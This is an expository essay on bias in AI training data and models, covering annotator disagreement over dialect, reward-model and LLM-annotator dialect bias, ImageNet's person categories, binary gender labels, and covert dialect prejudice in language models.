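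A line or two of context removed about a quarter of the "offensive" judgments. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and the paper acknowledges that some may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment does not establish which answers were correct, but it shows that the original labels depended on annotators not knowing something that a tweet's intended readers would have known.

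### What annotators believe

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied the annotators themselves. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. In a second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rating each post.

The effects were largest for posts that expressed prejudice against Black people. In the first study, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They also tended to rate posts in African American English as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. In the second study, conservative annotators rated posts in the dialect as somewhat more offensive. Racist beliefs had a similar effect, but it fell just short of statistical significance.

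White and Black annotators did not differ in how offensive they found the dialect, though the researchers had expected them to. This matters for the invented example, where insiders are people who understand the dialect. Many Black Americans don't use African American English, and some people who aren't Black do, so a company that recruited by race alone might not get the insiders it needed.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On the anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the researchers described this as a pilot study.

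### Preference ratings and reward models

Chatbot developers use annotators as well. An annotator typically reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. A common formula connects scores to choices:

P(an annotator prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If 60% of annotators prefer A, the difference in scores that fits best is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, while a penalty of strength *β* discourages it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the model started out giving A and B equally often, the ratio of A to B after complete training would be

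e^((*r*_A − *r*_B)/*β*) = 1.5^(1/*β*)

With *β* = 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1. Two in five annotators preferred B, but the chatbot would almost never give it, so a modest majority has nearly the same effect as it does in majority voting.

It therefore matters who the annotators are. According to Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, they are typically crowd workers, and most preference datasets come with little information about them. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the texts into African American English, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked, and measured how often each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12. When the prompt was in the dialect, all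 17 gave higher scores to answers in white mainstream English than to the same answers in the dialect.

In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the exchange was in the dialect.

Awkward writing may partly explain the reward models' scores, since speakers had rated an earlier sample of such converted texts only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On a separate collection of human-written pairs, six reward models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts and came mostly from social media, so they were unlike the material that reward models usually score. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on the dialect is therefore stronger than the evidence that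 they generally score it lower. The cause is also uncertain. Annotators may have marked the dialect down, or they may have seen too little of it for the reward models to learn what people prefer in it.

Language models also pick up dialect preferences from their training text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested favoured standard English, even when continuing a text written in African American English. But it isn't obvious which dialect a chatbot should use. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

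### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label data and have people check the labels. Munir and colleagues report that workers are much more likely to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree with it. If so, a person's approval adds less information than a judgment made without seeing the suggestion would.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models available early that year. He wrote 35 short texts in both standard and African American English, keeping the content the same, and had the models answer yes-or-no questions about them. The share of answers calling the tone professional was 77 percentage points lower on average for the African American English versions, and the share calling the writer educated was 69 points lower. Eighteen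 models rated the African American English versions as more toxic, and the average increase across all 19 was 9 points.

The dialect versions contained nothing more hostile than the originals, so the toxicity result cannot be defended by appealing to what "toxic" means. Some people would defend the first result that way, on the grounds that "professional" partly means "in standard English".

In a related test, the models rated people with names associated with Black Americans 3 points more hireable than people with white-sounding names. Writing in the dialect lowered hireability by 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected for names because auditors can easily test them, and have largely left dialect alone. Researchers usually check a model's labels by comparing a small sample with human labels, but Törnberg doubts that this would reveal the problem.

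Another 2026 study makes a case for using models. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic, instead of asking whether it was toxic. For the average of *k* such estimates, whether they come from people or models, the expected squared error is

*b*² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

Here *b* is the average bias, *V* is how much single estimates vary, and *γ* is the correlation between their errors. Only the last term shrinks as *k* grows, which is why hiring more outsiders does not help.

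The researchers used 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question. For women, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. An average of so few ratings is an imprecise estimate of a group's view. If 20% of a group finds a post offensive, one member's yes-or-no answer has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 as an estimate of that share, and the average of four answers has an error of 0.04. A model that put the share at 40%, twice the true figure, would also have an error of 0.04. The average of 50 answers would have an error of about 0.003.

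Models can therefore be a reasonable substitute when the alternative is three or four labels. But the model that Amin and colleagues examined made larger errors as groups became more specific, and its errors were larger for Black Americans than for white Americans. People were also better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Models thus did worst on the groups from which it is hardest to recruit annotators. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) found bias and unstable judgments when 17 models labelled hate speech in Bangla, and larger models were not reliably better.

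### What annotators can afford to say

All these calculations assume that annotators record what they think. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada describe why many of the Venezuelan and Argentine data workers they studied do not. Instructions repeatedly warned workers that the company could reprimand or dismiss them for departing from the guidelines. The software gave them no way to comment on a task. Workers often noticed errors in the tasks, but many kept quiet for fear of losing the job.

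The client also decides which answers annotators can choose from. Miceli and Posada found that most hate-speech labels for social media followed the categories protected by United States law, whatever country the annotators or users lived in.

Munir and colleagues describe a further effect in poorer countries, where workers try to guess what the client wants because they might not be paid for a rejected answer. In the dialect example, suppose half the insiders copied the outsiders' pattern to protect their pay. The insiders' rate of "offensive" answers would rise from 20% to 45%, and the rate for the whole pool from 60% to 65%. Later analysis could not recover the missing disagreement, because the workers would never have recorded it.

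Equipment affects who takes part, because about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and most annotation tasks are unusable on one. Mollema considers labelling to be intellectual work that is hidden in the finished product and for which workers get no proper credit. Better credit and pay would be fairer, but label quality probably depends more on whether workers can tell a client the guidelines are wrong without risking their income.

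### Keeping disagreement and recognising error

One response to these problems is to store every annotator's label. A model could then learn that 60% of annotators called the dialect post offensive, not just that the post is offensive. This preserves the uncertainty, but the 60% is still mostly the outsiders' opinion. Recording who gave each label makes the data more useful, because the rates of 70% and 20% are then visible separately.

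In jury learning, a model predicts how individual annotators would label an item, and the user chooses the make-up of a "jury" whose predicted votes decide the outcome. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. If half the jurors in the dialect example were insiders, each juror would have a 45% chance of voting "offensive", and adding jurors would improve the label. The method makes the choice of jurors explicit but does not settle who should choose them.

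Developers can also recruit people with first-hand knowledge of the subject. Munir and colleagues cite evidence that such people label specialised material more accurately than ordinary crowd workers. They also describe a study of hate speech in conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on up to 71% of the material, and local experts had to discuss the disputed items to settle them. Discussion is slow and expensive, so it suits test items and disputed cases better than millions of routine ones. Telling annotators the likely dialect, as Sap's team did, adds almost nothing to the cost of labelling.

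Some disagreement, however, is simply error. Annotators get tired, misread instructions or click at random to finish sooner. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered the correct category 87.3% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 94.4%. Each product had one correct category, so there was no reason to preserve the wrong labels as alternative perspectives.

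Offensiveness is less clear-cut, but it also involves questions of fact. An outsider who takes a friendly greeting for an insult has misunderstood what the author meant. Insiders who recognize the greeting as friendly are right on that point, so treating the outsider's reading as one valid perspective among several gives them too little credit.

The annotators who scored high on racist beliefs consistently rated anti-Black posts as less racist, so a rule that kept every consistent minority view would keep theirs too. A dataset's builders therefore have to decide whom to trust on which question. They could get better evidence for that decision by asking annotators for a short reason with each label. If someone writes that a phrase is a common greeting, other speakers of the dialect can confirm it.

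## Categories that leave people out or misname them

An annotator who recognises a friendly greeting in an unfamiliar dialect can label it correctly because "not offensive" is one of the options. If the right label is missing, even a perfectly informed annotator has to choose a wrong one. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into classes) is limited in the same way, because it can return only the classes its developers gave it.

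### Why a classifier has to choose

For a case *x*, a typical classifier calculates a score *z*ₖ for every class *k* on its list. It then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(class *k* | *x*) = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ), summed over every class *j* on the list

The denominator is the total of all the numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1 and leave nothing for "none of these".

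The percentage depends only on the difference between the scores. Suppose a program sorts photographs into men and women, and one photograph scores 6 for "man" and 4 for "woman". The result is 88% "man". A photograph that resembles neither class might score −4 and −6, which also gives 88% "man". The percentage therefore shows how much better one class fits than the other, but not whether either fits well.

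More careful labelling can't solve this. Let *u*(*x*) be the probability that a person belongs to no class on the list, and let *a*ₖ(*x*) be the share of such people whom annotators put in class *k*. If the annotators label everyone else correctly, training moves the prediction for class *k* towards

P(person belongs to *k* | *x*) + *u*(*x*) × *a*ₖ(*x*)

The shares *a*ₖ add up to 1 whatever the annotators do. Better instructions can only move people from one wrong class to another.

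Developers can reduce the false confidence by letting the program return no answer, giving each class a separate yes-or-no score so that all the scores can be low, or adding a class called "other". But none of these changes provides a name for the people who don't fit the existing classes.

### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet, a database of about 14 million labelled pictures, appeared in 2009 and became one of the main resources for training object-recognition programs. Members of the ImageNet team later audited its categories for people in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), which traces these categories to WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each WordNet noun they used, then paid crowd workers to discard the wrong ones.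 Each worker saw one category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. The builders did not ask workers whether a word such as "failure" should be a category at all.

Most researchers used a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories, only three of which described people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full database had 2,832 categories for people. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) describes a young man with a beer labelled "alcoholic", a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". Some category names were racist slurs. Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a person's appearance doesn't show their academic rank.

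Crawford, a researcher, and Paglen, an artist, trained a program called ImageNet Roulette on these categories alone and let people upload pictures of themselves. If the program found no face in a picture, it labelled the whole scene.

For the audit, twelve graduate students flagged categories that were or could be offensive. According to The Art Newspaper (2019), 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 in some contexts. The larger group included labels for religion and sexual orientation. Crowd workers then rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 on how easily each brought an image to mind, and the team recommended against training models on any that scored below 4.

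| Result of the audit | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or potentially offensive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Inoffensive but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Inoffensive and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All categories for people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

The team therefore advised against using 94% of the categories. ImageNet (2021) later announced that it had removed 2,702 of them, 28 more than the audit's figures imply.

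An inoffensive label can still be a bad one if the category is hard to picture. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is a philanthropist. Most pictures under "Bahamian" showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines returned the most distinctive pictures and that annotators agreed most readily on those.

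High accuracy does not prove that a category is visible in a picture. Yang's team trained a network on 143 of the inoffensive categories. It correctly classified 63.8% of test pictures in the categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% in the others, while random guessing would have scored 0.7%. The network scored 89% on "ancient", a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the category's pictures showed old artefacts.

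Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, partly credits ImageNet Roulette with prompting the revision. But the ImageNet team had started its project in September 2018 and disabled most downloads in January 2019, months before *Excavating AI* appeared. Public criticism may have sped up the work but is unlikely to have prompted it.

Crawford and Paglen argue that deleting offensive terms is not a real fix, because choosing categories for people is always political. Deletion also can't supply a missing category or change the copies people had already downloaded. It is still an improvement, because a model trained on the revised database can't label a child a loser.

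### Sorting people into men and women

ImageNet's categories for adult bodies were "adult male body" and "adult female body". The dataset also had a category called "hermaphrodite", an outdated and offensive term for intersex people, but this came under "bisexual", a subcategory of "sensualist".

Datasets made for analysing faces had the same two gender options. UTKFace, a dataset of more than 20,000 photographs from the University of Tennessee, records gender as 0 for male or 1 for female. IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset, with almost a million photographs, after critics showed that IBM's software often failed to recognise people with darker skin. The dataset added measurements of facial symmetry and skull shape but kept two genders, and it relied on three crowd workers' guesses about each person.

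A dataset that labels people only as "male" or "female" can mislabel transgender people in different ways. A trans man has a correct option, "male", but strangers looking at his photograph may choose "female". Asking him would fix the label. A non-binary person has no correct option, so the dataset could not record their answer even if they were asked.

An ordinary accuracy test would miss both errors. Suppose that annotators label everyone in 1,000 test photographs as a man or a woman, though ten of the people are non-binary, and that they also misgender five trans men and women. A model that agrees with every label would score 100% accuracy while being wrong about 15 people.

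To see who appeared in ImageNet's pictures, Yang and colleagues had annotators record gender as male, female or unsure. "Unsure" covered both unclear pictures and people with diverse gender expression, so the data might record only that an annotator was unsure of a non-binary person's gender. The team said it was measuring perceived gender, and it chose not to release the labels for individual pictures. Using such labels to find out whether women are missing from a category such as "programmer" is defensible, but using them in a program that decides how to treat a particular person would be much harder to defend.

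### A reporting form without the right box

People also run into fixed lists when they describe their own experiences. HeartMob, which the anti-harassment organisation Hollaback! launched in 2016, is an online community where targets of internet harassment can ask for support. To submit a case, users choose the type of harassment and its apparent motive from drop-down lists, and a moderator decides whether to approve the case.

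For *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (2017), Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues interviewed 18 HeartMob users. Some felt validated when the site accepted their experience as harassment. But one man, who had lost job opportunities over a former associate's defamatory posts, struggled to find "the right checkbox" and began to doubt that his experience counted as online harassment at all. A gay man looked for cases like his own and found no LGBT section. A woman whose former partner had created as many as 14 defamatory websites suggested sorting cases by behaviour and effect, so that isolated people could find each other.

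Users had similar trouble with the reporting tools of large platforms. One writer spent several hours reporting abusive tweets and estimated that the platform judged fewer than 10% of them threatening. She said that a message telling her to shut up and calling her a whore would not break the rules, because it wasn't a threat. Unlike women before the term "sexual harassment" existed, she had the words to describe what was happening, but using them made no difference under the platform's rules.

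The interviews can't establish how common these problems are, because the participants had volunteered, nearly all of them were white, and none identified as transgender. But the interviews do show that consulting the people affected does not guarantee a complete list of categories, since HeartMob's designers had worked with journalists, academics and activists who had all experienced severe harassment.

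The man without a checkbox is also a difficult case for Fricker's account. HeartMob served him badly, but he was white and heterosexual, and its designers had deliberately put marginalised users first. Society had not kept people like him from shaping its concepts, so it seems wrong to call his experience a hermeneutical injustice. Still, if a model were trained on HeartMob's reports, his case would be labelled only with whatever box he had settled for.

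### Stereotypes and rare cases

Hull argues that classification systems commit hermeneutical injustice because their categories reflect and perpetuate racial and other stereotypes, almost no matter how developers derive the categories. ImageNet supports the claim about stereotypes. It took category labels from WordNet, including insults, and its web searches returned stereotyped pictures even for respectable words. Most pictures under "mother", for instance, showed women holding children.

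It is less clear that a stereotype is always a hermeneutical injustice. When a program labels a child a loser, the label is insulting, but the child's parents have the words to object, and the child's life is no harder to understand or explain. Fricker's concept fits better when people must use the categories to get something they need, as on a reporting form. Some categories are also harmless or useful. Yang and colleagues mention identifying swimmers for safety monitoring. Hull's claim is therefore most convincing for categories such as race, sexuality and character, and weaker for activities anyone can see.

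Miragoli (2024), in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, traces the problem to how machine learning systems find patterns. In Miragoli's account, they rely on how often patterns occur, so they respond well to common requests and badly to rare ones. Miragoli calls this epistemic conformism, the tendency to treat information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. Online material mostly expresses the outlook of dominant groups, so the patterns lost are usually those of minorities.

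In Miragoli's main example, a girl who is attracted to other girls searches Google to understand her feelings and finds mostly heterosexual and sexualised material. The results leave her without an answer and also obstruct her attempt to inquire. Miragoli calls this obstruction zetetic injustice. In a parallel example, an academic committee stops a botany student from studying Indigenous methods of harvesting sweetgrass because the methods conflict with the scientific consensus. The student would have been wronged even if the consensus had been right. Miragoli also describes "testimonial spurning", in which a program processes an asylum seeker's truthful account but doesn't give it the effect it should have.

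Miragoli took the sweetgrass case from Robin Wall Kimmerer's book *Braiding Sweetgrass* (2013), but the two examples about software are hypothetical. The definition of conformism is also too strong. A model can learn a rare pattern if it has enough examples and the features distinguish them. But rarity does put people at a disadvantage, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that 98% of people who search for a phrase mean one thing by it and 2% mean another. Someone from the minority adds a word that the minority uses ten times as often as the majority does. The probability of the minority meaning is then

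(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) ≈ 17%

A system that returns only its best guess will still answer the majority's question unless the extra word is more than 49 times as common among the minority as among the majority.

Miragoli rejects high overall accuracy as a defence, arguing that how common a piece of information is should not determine its relevance. This goes too far, because frequency is good evidence of what an unknown person probably means. The guess becomes unfair when the system gives that person no practical way to correct it. Miragoli also concedes that conformism can filter out neo-Nazi claims as easily as the views of climate scientists, so favouring common patterns isn't always harmful.

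### When a simplification is unjust

One possible defense of all these systems is that every category simplifies. In *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston accepts that no representation is perfect and no dataset is ideal. Brown finds five arguments about classification in Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021). Three allow for a solution, such as revising the categories or not classifying people at all. The other two imply that there is none, because classification always exercises power or always distorts what it describes.

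If the last two are right, they strengthen the defence. A distortion found in every category can't explain why the category "loser" is worse than "skier", so critics need a way to tell an unjust simplification from an ordinary one.

Older classification systems suggest what to look for in machine learning systems. Under apartheid, South Africa assigned everyone to one of four racial groups, partly by appearance and reputation, and reclassified some people several times. The assigned group determined where a person could live and work. The Library of Congress once placed books on gay and lesbian subjects under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". The people this heading described were able to get it changed in 1972, after a long campaign by a group within the American Library Association, though the new heading was still a simplification.

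A simplification is therefore unjust when it ignores a difference that matters for how an institution will treat people, and those people can neither influence the categories nor get around them. By this standard, ImageNet's two grades of professor are silly but mostly harmless. Two gender options may be acceptable in a rough count of who appears in a set of pictures, but they are unjust in a system that turns people away for matching neither and offers no appeal.

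### Systems that write their own categories

Letting people describe themselves is one remedy, but it is of limited use if a later step sorts their answers into a short list. In 2014, Facebook added 56 gender options to "male" and "female", and by 2017 it offered 71, including a field that users could fill in themselves. Blackwell and colleagues point out that Facebook still needed gender to target advertisements, and that users might not know how its algorithms grouped their answers.

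Language models can describe a free-text account in their own words. This removes the formal problem, because the probabilities now cover every text the model could write, including the right one, but rare experiences are still at a disadvantage. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 harassment reports into categories it creates, and its developers keep only the categories with at least 20 reports. If 12 people describe defamatory websites, their reports will be put in other categories, and the statistics will not show the problem.

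Descriptions tailored to each person could also keep people apart. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* warns of "epistemic fragmentation" as systems become more personalised. Women arrived at the concept of sexual harassment by comparing their experiences, and some HeartMob users wanted better categories so that they could find others like themselves. A description unique to one person might not help them find others, even if it fits them perfectly.

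Mollema argues that language models also suppress differences between concepts, which would make their categories less open than they look. This is a philosophical argument, not a measurement. Researchers could test it by collecting accounts from people whose experiences don't fit existing forms, having a model propose categories for the accounts, and asking the writers whether the categories fit.

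## Text collections and language models

A language model that writes its own categories takes its vocabulary from its training text, most of which comes from the web. Some people write far more of that text than others, and writers leave out what seems too obvious to mention. Before training, developers also delete much of the text they collect.

### What people write down

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people mention them. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but they may well mention that one is green.

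Suppose that 30% of a country's surgeons are women. Writers think of a male surgeon as the normal case, so they state the surgeon's sex in only 5% of sentences about men but in 20% of sentences about women. Among the sentences that state it, the share about women is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) ≈ 63%

Phrases such as "woman surgeon" would therefore be more common in this text than phrases such as "male surgeon", although most surgeons are men. A model learns this pattern and also a different one in the pronouns, because writers use "he" or "she" whether or not the surgeon's sex seems worth mentioning.

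Who wrote the training text also matters. Mollema describes a study in which Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers on values, trust, religion and styles of thinking with those of people around the world. GPT's answers were most like those from a group of mainly Western countries, including the United States, Great Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. When asked to pair two of the words "bread", "lettuce" and "oven", GPT tended to pair bread with lettuce, which belong to the same category, as people in these countries do. People elsewhere more often pair bread with the oven that bakes it. Atari and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the training text, most of which came from such countries.

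### What filters delete

Raw web text includes a great deal of spam, pornography and abuse, which developers try to remove with automatic filters. A simple filter discards every page that contains a word from a list of banned terms. If a fraction *p* of a community's words are on the list and the words occur independently, a page of *n* words survives with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

90% of 1,000-word pages remain after filtering if one word in 10,000 is on the list, and 61% remain if five are. Two communities with nearly the same vocabulary can therefore lose very different shares of their pages.

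The makers of C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, applied a list of this kind. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, estimated that the filter removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people, including some that were neither offensive nor sexual.

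Developers have since added filters that score each page for quality or toxicity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises an audit by Deas and colleagues, who found that these filters also disproportionately removed African American English. The dialect made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, although *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* puts the number of speakers at over 30 million.

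Filters probably can't account for the whole shortage. Many speakers use standard English at school, at work and in anything they publish, so the dialect was already rarer on web pages than in conversation. Better filters would keep what people wrote in the dialect, but it would still be rarer in the collection than in speech.

### Word associations and next words

An early way to find out what a program had learned from text was to measure which words it treated as similar. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan did this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They used word embeddings, in which each word is a list of numbers and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. For a word *w*, they calculated

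*s*(*w*) = (average similarity of *w* to pleasant words) − (average similarity of *w* to unpleasant words)

To compare two sets of words, such as flowers and insects, they took the difference between the sets' average *s* and divided it by the standard deviation of *s* across both sets. Flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, and European American names more strongly than African American names. Psychologists had found the same associations by timing how fast people sorted words into pairs of categories.

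An embedding of this kind gives each word a single position, whereas a language model calculates new probabilities for every context. The model's average training loss is lowest when these probabilities match how often each word follows that context in the training text. A model that matched these frequencies perfectly would continue a text in African American English mostly in the same dialect, however rare that dialect was in the training text overall.

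*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this on 17,479 tweets. The researchers had another language model translate each tweet into standard English, and split both versions into an opening and a continuation. They then calculated the perplexity of each continuation:

perplexity = e^(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. All six models had lower perplexity for the standard English continuation, even after an opening in the dialect. The gap was largest for constructions such as "ain't nobody".

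The models do seem to favour standard English, but the perplexity results probably exaggerate by how much. A language model wrote the standard versions, and such text is usually easier for other language models to predict than people's tweets, with their varied spelling. When the researchers instead asked the models to choose the better continuation, the results were less uniform. After an opening in the dialect, Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 chose each about equally often. Gemma-3 chose the dialect 63% of the time, but only 43% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

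### Judging people by their dialect

A preference for standard English could be harmless if it affected only the model's style. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it also affects what models predict about a speaker. The paper adapts the matched guise, a linguistics experiment in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' characters.

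Their main material was 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. In simplified form, the association between an adjective *x* and the dialect is

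association(*x*) = average over all pairs of log[P(*x* | dialect version) / P(*x* | standard version)]

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair would contribute log 1.5, or about 0.41. The prompts never mentioned race. Because speakers of two dialects may also talk about different things, the team repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

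The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning at Princeton in 1933, in which Americans chose from a list the five words they thought best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table compares GPT-4's strongest associations with the answers people gave in the first and latest of these studies.

| Source | Five strongest associations |
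|---|---|
| People asked about African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People asked about African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4 asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4 given texts in African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes in the third row overt and those in the fourth covert. Across all the models, the covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people, and they most closely matched the ones recorded in 1933. People may have been less frank in 2012 than in 1933, so the comparison with recent human attitudes is less reliable than the comparison between GPT-4's two rows.

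The team then had the models match speakers to occupations. The jobs least associated with the dialect, such as psychologist, professor and economist, mostly required a degree. Those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard, along with singer, musician and comedian. An occupation's association with the dialect explained 19% of the variation in its prestige.

In two further experiments, the models decided hypothetical criminal cases in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. When the crime was unspecified, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. T5 did not follow this second pattern, an exception the researchers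 traced to T5 (base), one of its four versions. These percentages do not predict how often a real system would err, because courts do not decide cases on a single tweet. But the matched texts differed only in dialect, which does not justify different verdicts or sentences.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on texts containing random errors, and concluded that neither a general dislike of dialects nor a general dislike of errors could fully explain the results for African American English. Each feature of African American English that they tested, including "ain't" and the habitual "be", also evoked the stereotypes by itself. However, race is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant bias against speakers of every German dialect it tested, on every trait except friendliness.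 Racial prejudice and contempt for regional speech may both contribute.

### Human feedback and newer models

Hofmann's team compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5 to see what later training with human feedback changes, since OpenAI had used it only on GPT-3.5. The table shows how strongly each model associated stereotypical adjectives with African Americans or their dialect, and how favourable its top five adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

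| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes: strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt stereotypes: favourability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotypes: strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert stereotypes: favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both changes in the overt stereotypes were statistically significant, but neither change in the covert ones was. The experiment used only nine prompts per measure, so it could have missed a small improvement, and the two models may differ in more than human feedback. Still, the results do rule out an improvement in the covert stereotypes as large as that in the overt ones. Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect but showed more covert prejudice.

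Hofmann and colleagues think language models learn prejudice against Black speech from the web, which contains parodies of it, known as "mock ebonics", as well as open racism. Developers recognise open racism and remove much of it, first by filtering and then through human feedback. They have not done the same for dialect prejudice, and common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and Standard American English equally. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by training a model with and without the parodies.

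The effect persists in newer models. Törnberg tested 19 between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The dialect lowered ratings for professionalism and education, as described earlier. Compared with the same text in standard English, it also lowered the share of answers calling the writer intelligent by 18 percentage points and the share calling the writer self-disciplined by 15. It raised the share calling the text angry by 15 points. Names had much weaker effects. Those associated with Black Americans lowered ratings for self-discipline by 6 points and raised ratings for aggression by about 1.

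The questions about character used only 15 of Törnberg's 35 pairs of texts. Running each test 50 times gives a more reliable estimate of how the models respond to those texts, but it doesn't show how they would respond to other writing. The direction of the results is still hard to dismiss, because all 19 models rated the dialect versions as less professional and less educated.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs as Hofmann's team. They had three models from 2024 rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, and summarised the difference for each trait as

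*d* = (average difference between the two versions' ratings) / (standard deviation of those differences)

When the models rated tweets one at a time, most differences were small or moderate. For "articulate", *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in favour of standard English. The gaps generally widened when a model saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 they grew by 52% on average. Programs used in hiring and grading may have to rank people against each other, so an audit that scores one text at a time could underestimate their bias.

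Kondapally and colleagues also found that telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often increased the gap in side-by-side comparisons. They present this as contradicting Hofmann's finding that models say positive things when race is explicit. But Hofmann's team asked about African Americans in general, while Kondapally's team labeled each tweet with its dialect. A model could learn to praise a group when asked about it and still rate the group's way of writing as inarticulate.

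The same companies have since replaced all these models with later releases. But as of early 2026, none of these published tests had found a model free of the effect, and the companies had already had more than a year to respond to Hofmann's results.

### Copying, amplifying and reversing

Online text misrepresents the world, so a model can produce a distorted picture just by copying it. Guilbeault and colleagues (2025) found in *Age and gender distortion in online images and large language models* that online images and text portray women as younger than men, although census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men in the United States. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and it also gave higher ratings to older men.

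A model can also add to a pattern. In bias amplification, the difference between groups in a model's output has the same direction as in its training data but is larger. This can happen even when the model has learned the data perfectly. Suppose that after the words "The nurse said that", writers continued with "she" 70% of the time and "he" 30% of the time. A model that picks words at random according to these probabilities will reproduce the 70%. But developers often adjust the choice with a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes the probability to

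P(she) = 0.7^(1/*T*) / (0.7^(1/*T*) + 0.3^(1/*T*))

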